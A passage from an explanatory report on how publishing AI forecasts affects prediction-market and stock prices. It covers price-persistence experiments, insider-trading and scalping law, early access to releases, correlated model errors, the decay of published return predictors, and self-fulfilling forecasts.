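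The same database gives an estimate of how much of the price movement after a trade lasts. Across 6,223 markets, the median was 45.5%, and the middle half of markets ranged from 25% to 69%. Bartlett and O'Hara, using a different statistical method on Kalshi, found that the impact of orders was almost entirely permanent. The lasting share is therefore very uncertain. "Permanent" in this work means only that the effect outlasts the next several trades, which can take minutes in a busy market. Price reactions to large news events also vary in how long they last. Tsang and Yang (2026), in *Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets*, found that Polymarket's reaction to the first debate between Biden and Trump was largely temporary, while its reaction to the attempt on Trump's life persisted.

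### Random trades on Manifold

To find out how long a price change lasts, a researcher needs to know what the price would have been without it. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, solved this with a randomised experiment on 817 Manifold markets between December 2023 and April 2024. People on Manifold then traded in a play currency convertible into charitable donations. In a randomly chosen third of the markets, Rasooly and Rozzi bought Yes until the price rose by 5 percentage points. In another third they bought No until it fell by 5 points, and they left the rest alone. Every market had at least ten traders, and no bet could cost more than 200 units of the currency ($2).

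The bets opened a gap of 10 points between the average prices of the two groups. The gap was 7.5 points after a week and 6.9 after 30 days, so most of the first month's reversal came in the first week. After 60 days the gap was 5.6 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 8 points. Rasooly and Rozzi added the 60-day measurement after seeing how strong the 30-day results were, but the random assignment still makes it a fair comparison.

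Prices reversed faster in busier markets, and in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could look up an independent forecast. The table shows how much of the 10-point gap remained after a week.

| Market characteristic | Gap if yes | Gap if no | p-value of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 | 0.04 |
| Number of traders at or above the median | 6.7 | 8.3 | 0.06 |
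| Number of comments at or above the median | 6.9 | 8.4 | 0.07 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 | 0.10 |
| Total volume at or above the median | 6.9 | 8.1 | 0.19 |

All five differences are in the direction that Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicted, but only the first is significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi did not randomise these characteristics, so the bets may have had less effect on busy markets for some other reason.

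People may take less care with play money than with real money. In late 2024 Manifold introduced markets in a currency that users could redeem for dollars at close to one for one. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 of these markets, with 4-point bets that cost $15.72 on average. The initial gap of 8 points fell to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six, so 42% of it disappeared within a week, compared with 25% in the main experiment. But the new markets were busier. Among markets with trading in the previous 24 hours, the reversal was 43% with redeemable currency and 51% without, so there is little sign that real money caused the larger reversal.

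Both experiments are only a proxy for publishing a forecast, because Rasooly and Rozzi moved the price themselves, whereas a forecaster has to persuade other people to move it. Their results therefore show what happens after the price moves, but not how far a published forecast would move it initially.

The last step may differ too. Other traders saw a price change with no author or argument attached. A published AI forecast can come with a track record and pages of reasoning, which should make readers slower to bet against it. Traders were right to fully reverse the effect of the random bets, which contained no information, but they have no good reason to reverse a move caused by a forecast if the forecast is right. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest a future experiment on "manipulation through buzz", in which researchers leave comments and place no bets. That would be much closer to publishing a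 forecast.

A price change can also persist because nobody is paying attention, or because the people who disagree lack the money to correct it. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, 11 traders who learned nothing from the price reversed only 40% of a 5-point shock, and 61 such traders reversed 82%. When traders adopted the market price as their belief, they reversed none of the shock. Persistence on Manifold could come from any mixture of these causes. In a 1998 experiment at racetracks, where the crowd is large and the race is imminent, Camerer found that the effect of random bets vanished within about 20 minutes, though he cancelled his bets after about 12.

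*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) studies much larger distortions by simulating an election market. Each trader has a budget, a noisy signal of the truth and a learning rate. One is a "whale", a rich trader with a biased belief, who shifts the price in proportion to its share of the market's money multiplied by the size of its error. The shift lasts longer when the other traders learn slowly or copy the price. If many readers follow one AI forecast, their combined money should act much like a whale's, even if each of them bets only $50. The simulation can't supply a realistic value of k because the researchers chose the learning rates and budgets.

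### Published opinions about shares

Much older evidence on the effects of actual publication comes from the stock market. Researchers use event studies, which line up many publication dates and measure the abnormal return after each, meaning the share's return beyond what would be expected from the wider market's movement. If a recommendation contains new information, the price should stay at its new level. If the price rose only because readers bought at the same time, which economists call price pressure, it should fall back once they stop buying.

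Brad Barber and Douglas Loeffler applied this test in 1993 to the *Wall Street Journal*'s "Dartboard" column, a regular contest between stocks picked by professionals and stocks picked by throwing darts at the share listings. In the two days after publication, the professionals' picks had an average abnormal return of about 4%, and their trading volume was about twice normal. Part of the gain reversed within 25 trading days. Barber and Loeffler concluded that the column had caused some naive buying but also conveyed some information.

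Jeffrey Busse and Clifton Green studied a much shorter time scale in *Market Efficiency in Real Time* (2002). The television channel CNBC reported analysts' opinions on individual shares while the stock market was open. Prices began to respond within seconds and fully absorbed positive reports within a minute, but took about 15 minutes to absorb negative ones. Viewers could make a small profit on positive midday reports only if they traded within 15 seconds. A window of minutes is too short to rule out a slow reversal later, so the study is better evidence of how fast prices respond than of whether the reports contained new information. A "pre-publication" price recorded even a minute too late may therefore already be m1.

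*Market Madness?*, a 2012 paper by Joseph Engelberg, Caroline Sasseville and Jared Williams, documents the clearest case of price pressure. It studies the television show *Mad Money*, whose host, Jim Cramer, recommends shares after the stock market closes. The shares he told viewers to buy rose by about 2% overnight on average, then gave up the gain over the next few months. The pattern was strongest for small, illiquid shares that professional traders find hard to bet against. The overnight jump was also larger when more high-income households were watching, though audience size would matter less if prices were responding only to the quality of Cramer's advice. His recommendations to sell had little effect, perhaps because most viewers could act on them only if they already owned the shares.

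*Human Versus Machine*, a 2022 paper by Braiden Coleman, Kenneth Merkley and Joseph Pacelli, compared human analysts with "robo-analysts", programs that produce recommendations with some human help. Prices reacted only weakly in the days around a robo-analyst's recommendation, so there was hardly any initial jump to reverse. Yet portfolios built from the programs' buy recommendations later did better than portfolios built from the human analysts', because the programs' recommendations contained useful information that prices were slow to reflect. Those programs had a much smaller audience than Cramer, and prices may respond much faster to an AI forecaster that has just topped a public tournament.

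Reversal is a good test in large stock markets, where many professionals look for mispriced shares, but it works less well in a small prediction market. More than half of Rasooly and Rozzi's price gap remained after 60 days even though their bets contained no information, so a lasting move after an AI forecast would not show that the forecast was any good. Prediction markets have the advantage that every contract eventually settles, so an evaluator can check over many questions whether m1 had a lower Brier loss than m0. In the running example, a move from 0.50 to 0.66 lowers the market's expected loss by 0.0384 if the true probability is 0.70, and raises it by 0.0256 if it is 0.50.

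## Trading on a forecast before it is published

The price just before publication is a fair benchmark only if nobody has already traded on the forecast. The forecaster's staff could do this, as could customers who pay to see forecasts early. Outsiders may also be able to predict the forecast by running a similar model on the same public information.

Suppose again that a contract trades at 0.50 and that the forecast and the true probability are both 0.70. The forecaster's edge over the price is 0.04. If an employee buys the contract the night before publication and pushes the price up to 0.60, an evaluator who takes the official snapshot a minute before publication will measure an edge of only 0.01.

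Several insiders trading independently would reduce the forecaster's edge further. In Kyle's model, four of them would move the price to 0.66 on average before the public sees the forecast, leaving an edge of only 0.0016.

Early trading also hides part of the forecast's effect on the price. Suppose the forecast is 0.70 and early trading has already raised the price from 0.50 to 0.60. If readers then raise it to 0.66 after publication, the evaluator sees a rise of 6 points and calculates a pass-through of 0.6. The forecast has moved the price by 16 points in total, so the pass-through is 0.8.

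An earlier snapshot avoids these errors but can overstate the forecaster's edge. Suppose nobody leaked anything, and the price rose from 0.50 on Monday to 0.60 on Tuesday because of a weak jobs report. On Wednesday the forecaster, having read the same report, publishes 0.70. Its edge over Monday's price is 0.04, but 0.03 of that is credit for news that traders already had. The prices are the same as in the leak example, so an evaluator can't tell from prices alone which snapshot to use.

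The speed of AI forecasters makes it easier to take a snapshot of the market price before insiders can trade on the forecast. If a research run takes five minutes, the evaluator can take the snapshot just before it starts, when no insider knows the result, and little news will arrive before the run ends. This doesn't work for a company that reruns the same question every day, because yesterday's forecast is a good guide to today's.

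### Trading by the forecaster and its staff

Scalping is buying something, recommending it and then selling after the price rises. An insider who pushes the price from 50 to 60 cents pays about 55 cents a contract on average and can sell for up to 66 cents after publication, whether or not the forecast is right.

The leading US case on scalping is *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963). The company, an investment adviser, sent a monthly report to about 5,000 subscribers. Six times in 1960, it bought shares shortly before recommending them as long-term investments, then sold them at a profit when the price rose. A lower court accepted that the company believed its own advice. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that courts could order it to disclose the practice, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not have to prove intent to harm clients. The Court worried that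 such an adviser might choose shares for how subscribers would react rather than for their long-run prospects.

This duty of disclosure applies to investment advisers, and a company that posts the same probabilities for everyone may not be one. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the SEC tried to stop Christopher Lowe from publishing investment newsletters after revoking his firm's registration over his criminal convictions. The Supreme Court ruled that the newsletters gave no personal advice and so fell under an exclusion for genuine publications of general and regular circulation. It also noted that nobody had suggested Lowe was using them to promote shares in which he had an interest. A publisher who scalps would therefore have a weaker claim to the exclusion, and general fraud laws apply to publishers anyway.

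Employees who leak a publisher's unpublished material to traders can also be guilty of defrauding their employer. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), a *Wall Street Journal* columnist told brokers what his upcoming columns would say, and their trades made about $690,000. The Supreme Court upheld convictions for mail and wire fraud because the contents and timing of the columns were the newspaper's confidential property.

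The strictest rule is Rule 5280 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. It forbids member brokerages to adjust their holdings of a security because they know the content or timing of an unpublished research report, and requires them to restrict the flow of information from their researchers to their traders. The rule does not apply to AI forecasting companies that are not FINRA members.

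### The rules in prediction markets

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, supervises Kalshi. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading Law* (2026) explains that the CFTC's Rule 180.1 prohibits fraud and deception but does not ban all trading on important non-public information. Liability usually requires misappropriation, which means using confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. An employee who secretly trades on a forecasting company's unpublished forecast is probably misappropriating it. The company itself would not be, because it owes no such duty when it trades on its own research.

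Kalshi's own rules go further and bar anyone who has any influence on the outcome, however small, from trading. Read literally, this would bar any forecaster whose influence on the event, a, is not zero, such as an election forecaster whose published numbers affect turnout. The rules also bar insiders who have non-public information about the subject of the contract. It is unclear whether an unpublished forecast of a rate cut counts as such information, since it does not come from the central bank. It would surely count if the contract were about what the forecast will say.

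Enforcement began only recently. Kalshi fined and suspended a political candidate who had traded on his own candidacy, and an employee of a company affiliated with a YouTube channel who had traded on the channel's videos. In February 2026 the CFTC said in an advisory that both had "potentially" violated Rule 180.1. In April it brought its first insider-trading case involving event contracts, against a trader named Van Dyke for bets related to the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. According to Mondaq's *CFTC brings first of its kind insider trading action*, the case was also the first use of the "Eddie Murphy Rule" against misusing government information. The nickname comes from the film *Trading Places*, in which traders scheme to get an orange crop report early.

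None of these cases involved an unpublished forecast. The closest precedent the Congressional Research Service discusses involved OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles. An employee bought items before the site featured them, and a jury convicted him of wire fraud. An appeals court vacated the conviction because the judge had not told the jury that the information needed to have commercial value to OpenSea. By that standard, prosecutors would have an easier case against someone who traded on forecasts that a company sells than on forecasts that a research group gives away.

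### Early access for paying customers

A forecasting company may also sell early access openly. The best evidence on how fast prices then adjust comes from the University of Michigan's survey of consumer sentiment. From 2007, Thomson Reuters sent the survey's index to a small group of high-speed traders at 9:54:58, two seconds before its wider release. Hu, Pan and Wang (2017), in *Early peek advantage?*, studied trading in futures on the S&P 500 share index around these releases from January 2009 to June 2013.

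In the first second of early access, traders exchanged 2,855 contracts on average, compared with 87 per second on days without news. The price fell by 0.10% in that second on bad news and rose by 0.07% on good news. Between 85% and 89% of the move came in the first 200 milliseconds. The price did not move significantly in the next second, and it did not drift after the wider release.

Hu and colleagues tested whether early access was responsible by comparing the Michigan survey with a business survey from the Institute for Supply Management, which had no early release. Surprises in the two surveys had almost the same effect on the futures price in the first second. The price then kept moving for another four seconds after the business survey, but not after the Michigan survey. When Thomson Reuters suspended early access in July 2013, the same slower adjustment appeared after the Michigan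 survey.

Hu and colleagues conclude that early access made the market more efficient and did not disadvantage ordinary investors, who could avoid trading in those two seconds. However, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2019) found in *Tiered Information Disclosure* that high-speed traders made substantial profits on individual shares during the two seconds, which is consistent with higher costs for the people who traded with them.

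A price from 9:54:59 is useless as a benchmark because it already reflects the whole survey. The pre-publication price m0 must therefore come from before the first customer sees the forecast. Prediction markets have far less trading than S&P 500 futures and may adjust much more slowly, but a customer who gets a forecast a day early has plenty of time to trade on it.

### The crop-report lock-up

The US Department of Agriculture has long guarded its crop reports against leaks and early access because they can move grain prices sharply. In 1905, a scandal broke out after a department statistician leaked cotton figures to speculators. Analysts now finish the most sensitive reports in a sealed part of the department's headquarters, with guards at the doors, the blinds closed, and no phone or internet connection. Nobody may leave until the release at noon. Survey data from the most important states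 stay encrypted until this lock-up begins, so nobody can work out the national figure beforehand.

The department used to let reporters into the lock-up to prepare stories they would send at the moment of release. It ended this in 2018 because news agencies' clients could receive the figures slightly before people loading the department's website.

An AI company could adopt the main features at little expense. It could produce the final forecast on an isolated machine shortly before release, forbid staff to trade on the question, and publish to everyone at once. It would also have to stop answering the same question for individual customers, who could otherwise buy what amounts to an advance copy of the forecast. Alexander's run on FutureSearch cost eight dollars.

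A lock-up can't stop anyone from making the same estimate independently. Private firms survey farmers and study satellite images to anticipate the crop reports, and traders act on their estimates.

### Running a similar model

A language model's forecast may be easier to anticipate than a crop report, because an outsider can often rent the same model, give it the same news and average several runs. The resulting estimate doesn't have to be exact. If the contract trades at 0.50 and the estimate is 0.65, the outsider has good reason to buy before the official forecast of 0.70 appears. This trading uses only public information, so it breaches no duty of confidentiality.

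Copies of one model do tend to make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, trade in a simulated market on questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. If ρ is the average correlation, N forecasters are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

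independent ones, so the ten copies were worth about 1.4. Across four different model families the correlation was 0.40, and ten forecasters were worth 2.2. Begin and colleagues attribute much of the similarity to preference training, in which developers train a model towards the answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. But these were small models answering questions with known answers, which is some way from forecasting.

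In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on real forecasting questions, 568 of them from Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like a single forecaster with some noise. This conclusion is too strong, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome. Both models' errors contain the same outcome, so they would be correlated even if the forecasts were unrelated. Two forecasters who independently pick random numbers around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, would have an error correlation of 0.96 on evenly split questions. An outsider needs to know how close one model's forecasts are to another's, which this correlation does not measure. Begin and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring answers as right or wrong, so that independent random guesses would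 be uncorrelated.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 market scenarios and compared their trading decisions, after removing the part of each model's decisions that responded to the gap between price and value. The remaining parts were more strongly correlated between more capable models, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. The evidence is limited because seven models give only 21 overlapping pairs. If the pattern holds, an outsider may not need a model from the same company to copy a forecast, and copying will get easier as models improve.

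In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected live daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large shares, mostly in technology, between February and November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same share, all three calls were "buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after a fall. Of Claude's 1,109 calls, 1,089 were "buy". Recommendations that hardly ever change are easy to predict, but they also give traders little to act on.

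An outsider may also need to match the wording of the forecaster's sources. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets with agents from three small model families and varied how a company announced layoffs. Agents using the Mistral model traded in 14.0% of opportunities when the announcement was purely factual and 74.7% when it was explanatory. Agents from the other two families traded slightly less with the explanatory version.

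Agents can trade alike without copying one another. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents followed the crowd less than humans and relied mostly on their own information. If that information is the same public news, and the agents interpret it the same way, their orders will still be similar. The survey found no study that had applied standard measures of herding to live trading by AI agents.

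Researchers also haven't tested how well outsiders can predict what a commercial forecaster will publish, although the experiment would be simple. A researcher could run public models on a company's questions the day before publication, then check whether the models' answers predict the published forecasts better than the market price does.

If traders using copies of the same model move the price before publication, the forecaster's measured edge will shrink just as it does after a leak. Here the smaller edge is fair, because the traders reached the same conclusion without the forecaster's help. Scoring against an earlier price snapshot would give the forecaster credit for work that other users of the model had already done.

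## Why a forecaster's advantage shrinks once others use it

Suppose a company's forecasts beat the market price by 0.04 in its first year and by only 0.01 in its second. Readers may have moved the price towards the forecasts before the evaluator recorded it. Rivals may have found the same information independently and traded on it first. The first year's record may also have been partly luck and overstated the forecaster's skill.

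The losses behind the edge help to distinguish these causes. Take questions like the earlier example, where the forecast and the true probability are both 0.70 and the price is 0.50. In the first year the forecaster's average Brier loss is 0.21, and the price's is 0.25 both before and after publication. If the second year's questions are equally hard, the losses should look like this:

| Why the edge fell to 0.01 | Forecaster's loss | Loss of price before publication | Loss of price after publication |
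|---|---|---|---|
| Readers traded on the forecasts | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Rivals had already traded on the same information | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| The first year was lucky | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Real records are harder to interpret because question difficulty varies from year to year and all three causes can operate at once. If a company updates its forecasts daily, the "before" price already reflects yesterday's forecast, so trading by its own readers can look like trading by rivals.

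Luck can greatly inflate a system's measured edge when its developer has tuned it on past questions. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions, none with any real edge, on 100 questions, and each version's forecast differs from the market price by 20 points every time. If the versions' luck is independent, the best one will have an apparent edge of about 0.037 on average. That edge will disappear on new questions even if nobody reads the forecasts.

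### Why some edge has to survive

If a price already reflected all the information anyone could find, nobody would pay to find more, and the price would then have no way to absorb new information. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models this paradox. Traders can pay a cost c to learn something about an asset's value, or infer what they can from the price for free. Random changes in supply also move the price, so it only partly reveals what the informed traders know.

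As more traders pay for the information, each of them gains less from it. The price reveals more to everyone else, and there are fewer uninformed people to trade with. Traders stop joining the informed group when the remaining advantage just covers the cost. At that point, the share of the information that is missing from the price is

(e^(2αc) − 1) / n

where α measures the traders' aversion to risk, and n is the variance in the asset's value that the information explains divided by the variance it leaves unexplained. If n is 1 and αc is 0.05, about 10.5% of the information is missing. Halving the cost reduces this to 5.1%. The amount of random noise does not appear in the formula, because extra noise makes research more profitable and attracts enough informed traders to cancel its effect.

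The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how large an edge can persist because AI forecasts cost money. Alexander's forecast on FutureSearch cost eight dollars. On an automated market maker with liquidity parameter b, a trader who moves the price to the forecast expects a profit of b times the forecast's edge under the log score. When prices are near 50 cents, this is about 2b times its Brier edge. With b = 1,000, an eight-dollar forecast pays for itself if its average Brier edge is above 0.004, which for an accurate forecaster means a typical gap of about 6 points from the price. At 80 cents per forecast, a gap of 2 points would be enough.

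In a market as deep as Ibrahim and Zaki estimate the typical Polymarket contract to be, a pricing gap of less than half a point would cover the cost of an eight-dollar forecast. Fees and spreads can add up to nearly three cents a contract, so they would keep other traders from eroding much more of the forecaster's edge than research costs would.

Eight dollars is also only the cost of one run. Someone has to build and test the system, fund the trades and deal with the exchange's rules. This extra work and expense may keep professional firms out of small markets. Baird-Remba (2026) reported in *Will Kalshi and Polymarket win over prop shops?* that Jump Trading, Susquehanna and a few other market-makers were trying prediction markets, but that most were holding off because of patchy liquidity and legal concerns. Only the first trader to act gets the full profit, because someone who runs the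 same model an hour later pays another eight dollars after the price has already been corrected.

Grossman and Stiglitz also expected very cheap information to reduce trading, since people who know the same things have less reason to trade with each other. If most users of an exchange consulted the same AI, prices could be accurate even with little trading.

### What happened to published stock predictors

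The most detailed evidence on how publication reduces a forecaster's advantage comes from academic finance. Since the 1970s, researchers have published hundreds of characteristics that seem to predict which shares will do better than others, such as a low price relative to the company's book value. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 of these predictors from 80 studies. For each one, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest, then compared that return across three periods.

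| Period | Average length | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| The original study's sample | 323 months | 0.582% |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% |

A regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier returns gives declines of 26% before publication and 58% after it. (The simple averages in the table fall by 31% and 55%.)

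A pattern found by luck should vanish as soon as new data arrive, whether or not the paper has come out. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26% drop in the middle period as the most that luck and overfitting can explain, since some investors read drafts and trade before publication, which also lowers returns. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the published research.

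Several other results support this explanation. After publication, trading volume rose in the shares the predictors identified, and short sellers bet more heavily against those with low predicted returns. Returns after publication were lower for predictors whose shares were cheap and safe to trade, as one would expect if traders were competing the profits away. The decline was still 53% after McLean and Pontiff removed everything that affected all the predictors in the same month, so it was not just a general trend.

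Returns stayed at roughly their pre-publication level for two years after the paper appeared and fell further only in the third. Investors may have been slow to read or trust the research, but estimates for single years are noisy.

Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, point out that the 26% figure has a standard error of about 10 points, so luck could account for anything from none of the original return to 46% of it. They get a more precise answer from the strength of the published results. In their simplest model, a predictor's true strength, measured in standard errors, is on average its reported strength multiplied by

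1 − 1/(1 + σ²)

where σ is how widely true strength varies among the ideas that researchers try. For stock predictors σ is about 3, so the published results are about 10% too high. Three more elaborate studies put the bias at 10% to 15%. Chen and Zimmermann conclude that most of the later decay reflects real changes in returns.

The correction is small for stock predictors but could be much larger for AI forecasters. If most AI systems' true edges were about as small as the noise in measuring them, σ would be 1, and an evaluator should halve the measured edge. None of the 527 sets of forecasts that Dominus tested on ForecastBench clearly beat the market, so a σ of 3 seems too high.

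However, a real fall in returns can have causes other than publication. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) searched 29,000 accounting ratios for any that would have predicted returns during the sample periods of about 200 published predictors. They used no economic theory and ignored whether anyone had written about a ratio. After those periods ended, the ratios they found kept 51% of their original returns, compared with 53% for the published predictors.

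If academic papers were the main cause of the decay, the mined ratios' returns should have fallen less. Rivals may have found the same patterns independently, and cheaper trading and better data could also have reduced both groups' returns even without publication.

The comparison still doesn't rule out an effect of publication. Many of the mined ratios measure the same things as the published predictors, such as investment and share issuance, so trading on a published predictor could also weaken similar unpublished ratios. The mined ratios may also have owed more of their initial performance to luck. In addition, Chen and colleagues count time from the end of the sample, whereas McLean and Pontiff distinguish between the months before and after publication.

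Results from other countries show that a pattern can persist after publication. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, examined 241 predictors in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States, although investors elsewhere could read the same journals. They suggest that barriers to arbitrage (trading that corrects inconsistent prices) keep national markets separate. They also conclude that the patterns mostly reflect real mispricing, which makes luck a poor explanation for the American decline.

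A published AI forecast will probably lose its edge fastest where many well-funded traders can act on it at low cost. A forecast about a large US company may lose its edge within minutes, while an equally good forecast in a small prediction market may keep its edge for weeks.

### Language models that trade on news

*Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) is the best-known early test of a language model as a stock picker. Lopez-Lira and Tang gave GPT-4 news headlines about 4,123 US companies and asked whether each was good or bad for the share price. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended. They then simulated buying the shares with good news and betting against those with bad news.

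GPT-4 predicted the market's first reaction to overnight news very well. A portfolio based on its answers would have gained on 93.3% of days, but only for someone who could trade before the news came out. Investors who had to wait until the market opened would have gained on 58% of days and earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs. That profit came from prices taking about two days to adjust fully, mostly for small companies and after bad news, and few investors could trade cheaply enough to earn it.

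The October 2025 version of the paper also reports the strategy's Sharpe ratio, which is its average return divided by its volatility, over time. The ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang's theoretical model predicts such a decline. As more traders act on the same language model's forecasts, the first price after the news moves closer to the price those forecasts imply, leaving less profit for later traders. In the theoretical model, wider use of good language models also makes prices more accurate.

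Lopez-Lira and Tang call the evidence "suggestive", and even that may overstate its strength. A Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2 when measured over one quarter and about 1.5 when measured over five months. The fall from 2022 to 2024 could easily be chance. The fall from the first quarter to the last five months is about two standard errors, but more than half of it had happened by 2022, and ChatGPT wasn't released until November of that year. The version of GPT-4 in the study dates from March 2023, so investors could not have used it to trade in 2022. They note that hedge funds and other asset managers were already adopting generative AI in 2022, which could explain some of the decline, but so could changes in market conditions.

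Lopez-Lira thought the basic strategy had probably stopped working but might do better in less efficient markets, according to i3-invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*. Newer systems may still have an edge, since *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) reports that AI agents can predict stock returns. These results fit together if each generation of models finds information that the last one missed, then loses its advantage as other people adopt it. Alur and colleagues similarly warn that widely available AI forecasters may make later forecasting harder in financial markets, so systems would have to keep evolving.

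A forecaster can therefore improve and only keep the same edge, because other traders are absorbing more of its information. If it doesn't improve, it can lose its edge even though it is as accurate as before.

### Automated traders on Kalshi and Polymarket

On Kalshi, very active traders account for most of the money traded. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) groups users by their number of trades.

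| Number of trades | Share of users | Share of dollar volume | Profit as a share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

Someone who has made more than 5,000 trades is probably using a program or watching the market all day. The 78.7% is therefore only a rough guide to the share of automated trading, and it does not measure how many of the programs use language models.

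The profits are also hard to interpret. People who lose money tend to quit before their five-thousandth trade, so the most active group would look better than the others even if practice and software made no difference. Some traders in that group may profit from the gap between buying and selling prices, which takes little forecasting skill. The groups' results also add up to a gain of about 0.3% of volume, although trading fees should leave users as a whole with a loss. Incentive payments or missing accounts might explain the discrepancy.

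Automated traders on Polymarket have also made money without forecasting anything. If Yes costs 55 cents and No costs 43 cents, a program can buy both for 98 cents and receive a dollar whatever the outcome. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) estimates that traders made about $39.6 million from inconsistent prices like these. The most successful account made about $2 million, and some of the largest showed "bot-like behaviour" in how often they traded. Such trading makes prices more consistent with one another, but consistent prices can still be inaccurate forecasts of the event.

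This evidence doesn't show whether automated traders' profits have risen or fallen, or whether prices have become more accurate as AI forecasters spread. *Polymarket-v1 Database* finds that between 2022 and 2026, contracts priced at 30 cents or less were too expensive on average, while those at 40 cents or more were too cheap. Traders have known about this bias from horse racing for decades, so its survival suggests that even simple advantages can last. But a four-year average could hide a large improvement in accuracy near the end.

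Comparing the average accuracy of market prices from one year to the next would not show whether they had become more accurate, because the mix of questions changes so quickly. Radde (2026), in *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July*, reports that sports accounted for most of the increase in volume on Kalshi and Polymarket. A fairer comparison would follow one recurring question, such as the monthly inflation figure, and measure the price's error at the same number of days before each release.

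### A smaller edge and a better price

When readers trade on a good forecast, the edge that the forecaster loses turns into accuracy that the price gains. For any forecast and any true probability,

(m0 − q)² − (p − q)² = [(m0 − q)² − (m1 − q)²] + [(m1 − q)² − (p − q)²]

The left-hand side is the forecaster's edge over the old price. The first bracket on the right is the improvement in the price, and the second is the forecaster's edge over the new price.

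In the main example, the forecaster's edge over the old price is 0.04. If few people trust the forecaster and the pass-through k is 0.2, the price improves by 0.0144 and the forecaster keeps an edge of 0.0256 over it. Once more people trust the forecaster and k reaches 0.8, the price improves by 0.0384 and the remaining edge is 0.0016. An evaluator who uses the later price would see the forecaster's advantage fall by 94% while its contribution to the price more than doubled.

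The advantage from stock predictors shrank in much the same way once investors traded on them. McLean told Fortune (2012) that trading on published research brings prices "more in line with fundamental values", which is also why the strategies stop making money.

A small edge can accompany either a small or a large contribution. If rivals have moved the price to 0.66 before the forecaster publishes anything, a forecast of 0.70 can improve it by at most 0.0016. If the forecaster's own earlier forecasts moved the price to 0.66, the edge is just as small, but the forecaster has already improved the price by 0.0384. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs the price from before the first forecast on that question and some evidence of why it moved.

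The forecaster's edge can also grow even if its forecasts do not improve. If a free public forecast is good enough, rivals may stop paying for their own research. Prices before publication would then become less accurate, which would increase the forecaster's edge over them.

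## How a public forecast can make itself true or false

In most of the examples so far, a forecast moves the price but doesn't affect the event. If readers' reactions to the forecast also affect the event, the true probability q depends on the published forecast p. A forecaster who knows exactly what would have happened without a forecast can then still be wrong after publishing one.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because businesses would react to an authoritative forecast and their reactions would falsify it. Correcting the forecast for those reactions doesn't obviously help, because businesses will react to the corrected forecast too.

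### A forecast that remains correct

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani answered Morgenstern for prices, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon answered him for elections. They showed that a correct public forecast exists whenever the public's reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

A square graph shows why, with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The public's reaction is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal, because no probability is below 0, and ends on or below it, because none is above 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that any such curve drawn without lifting the pencil must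 touch the diagonal. Where it does, at what is called a fixed point, the forecast is still correct after everyone has reacted to it.

Suppose the chance of a traffic jam on a bridge is 90% when the published forecast is 0%, and falls by half a percentage point for every point added to the forecast, because drivers choose another road. If the forecast is p, the chance of a jam is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, and the forecaster's influence on the event, a, is −0.5. A forecast of 90% would be wrong because publishing it would cut the chance to 45%. The correct forecast is 60%, because the chance of a jam is 60% once drivers have reacted to it.

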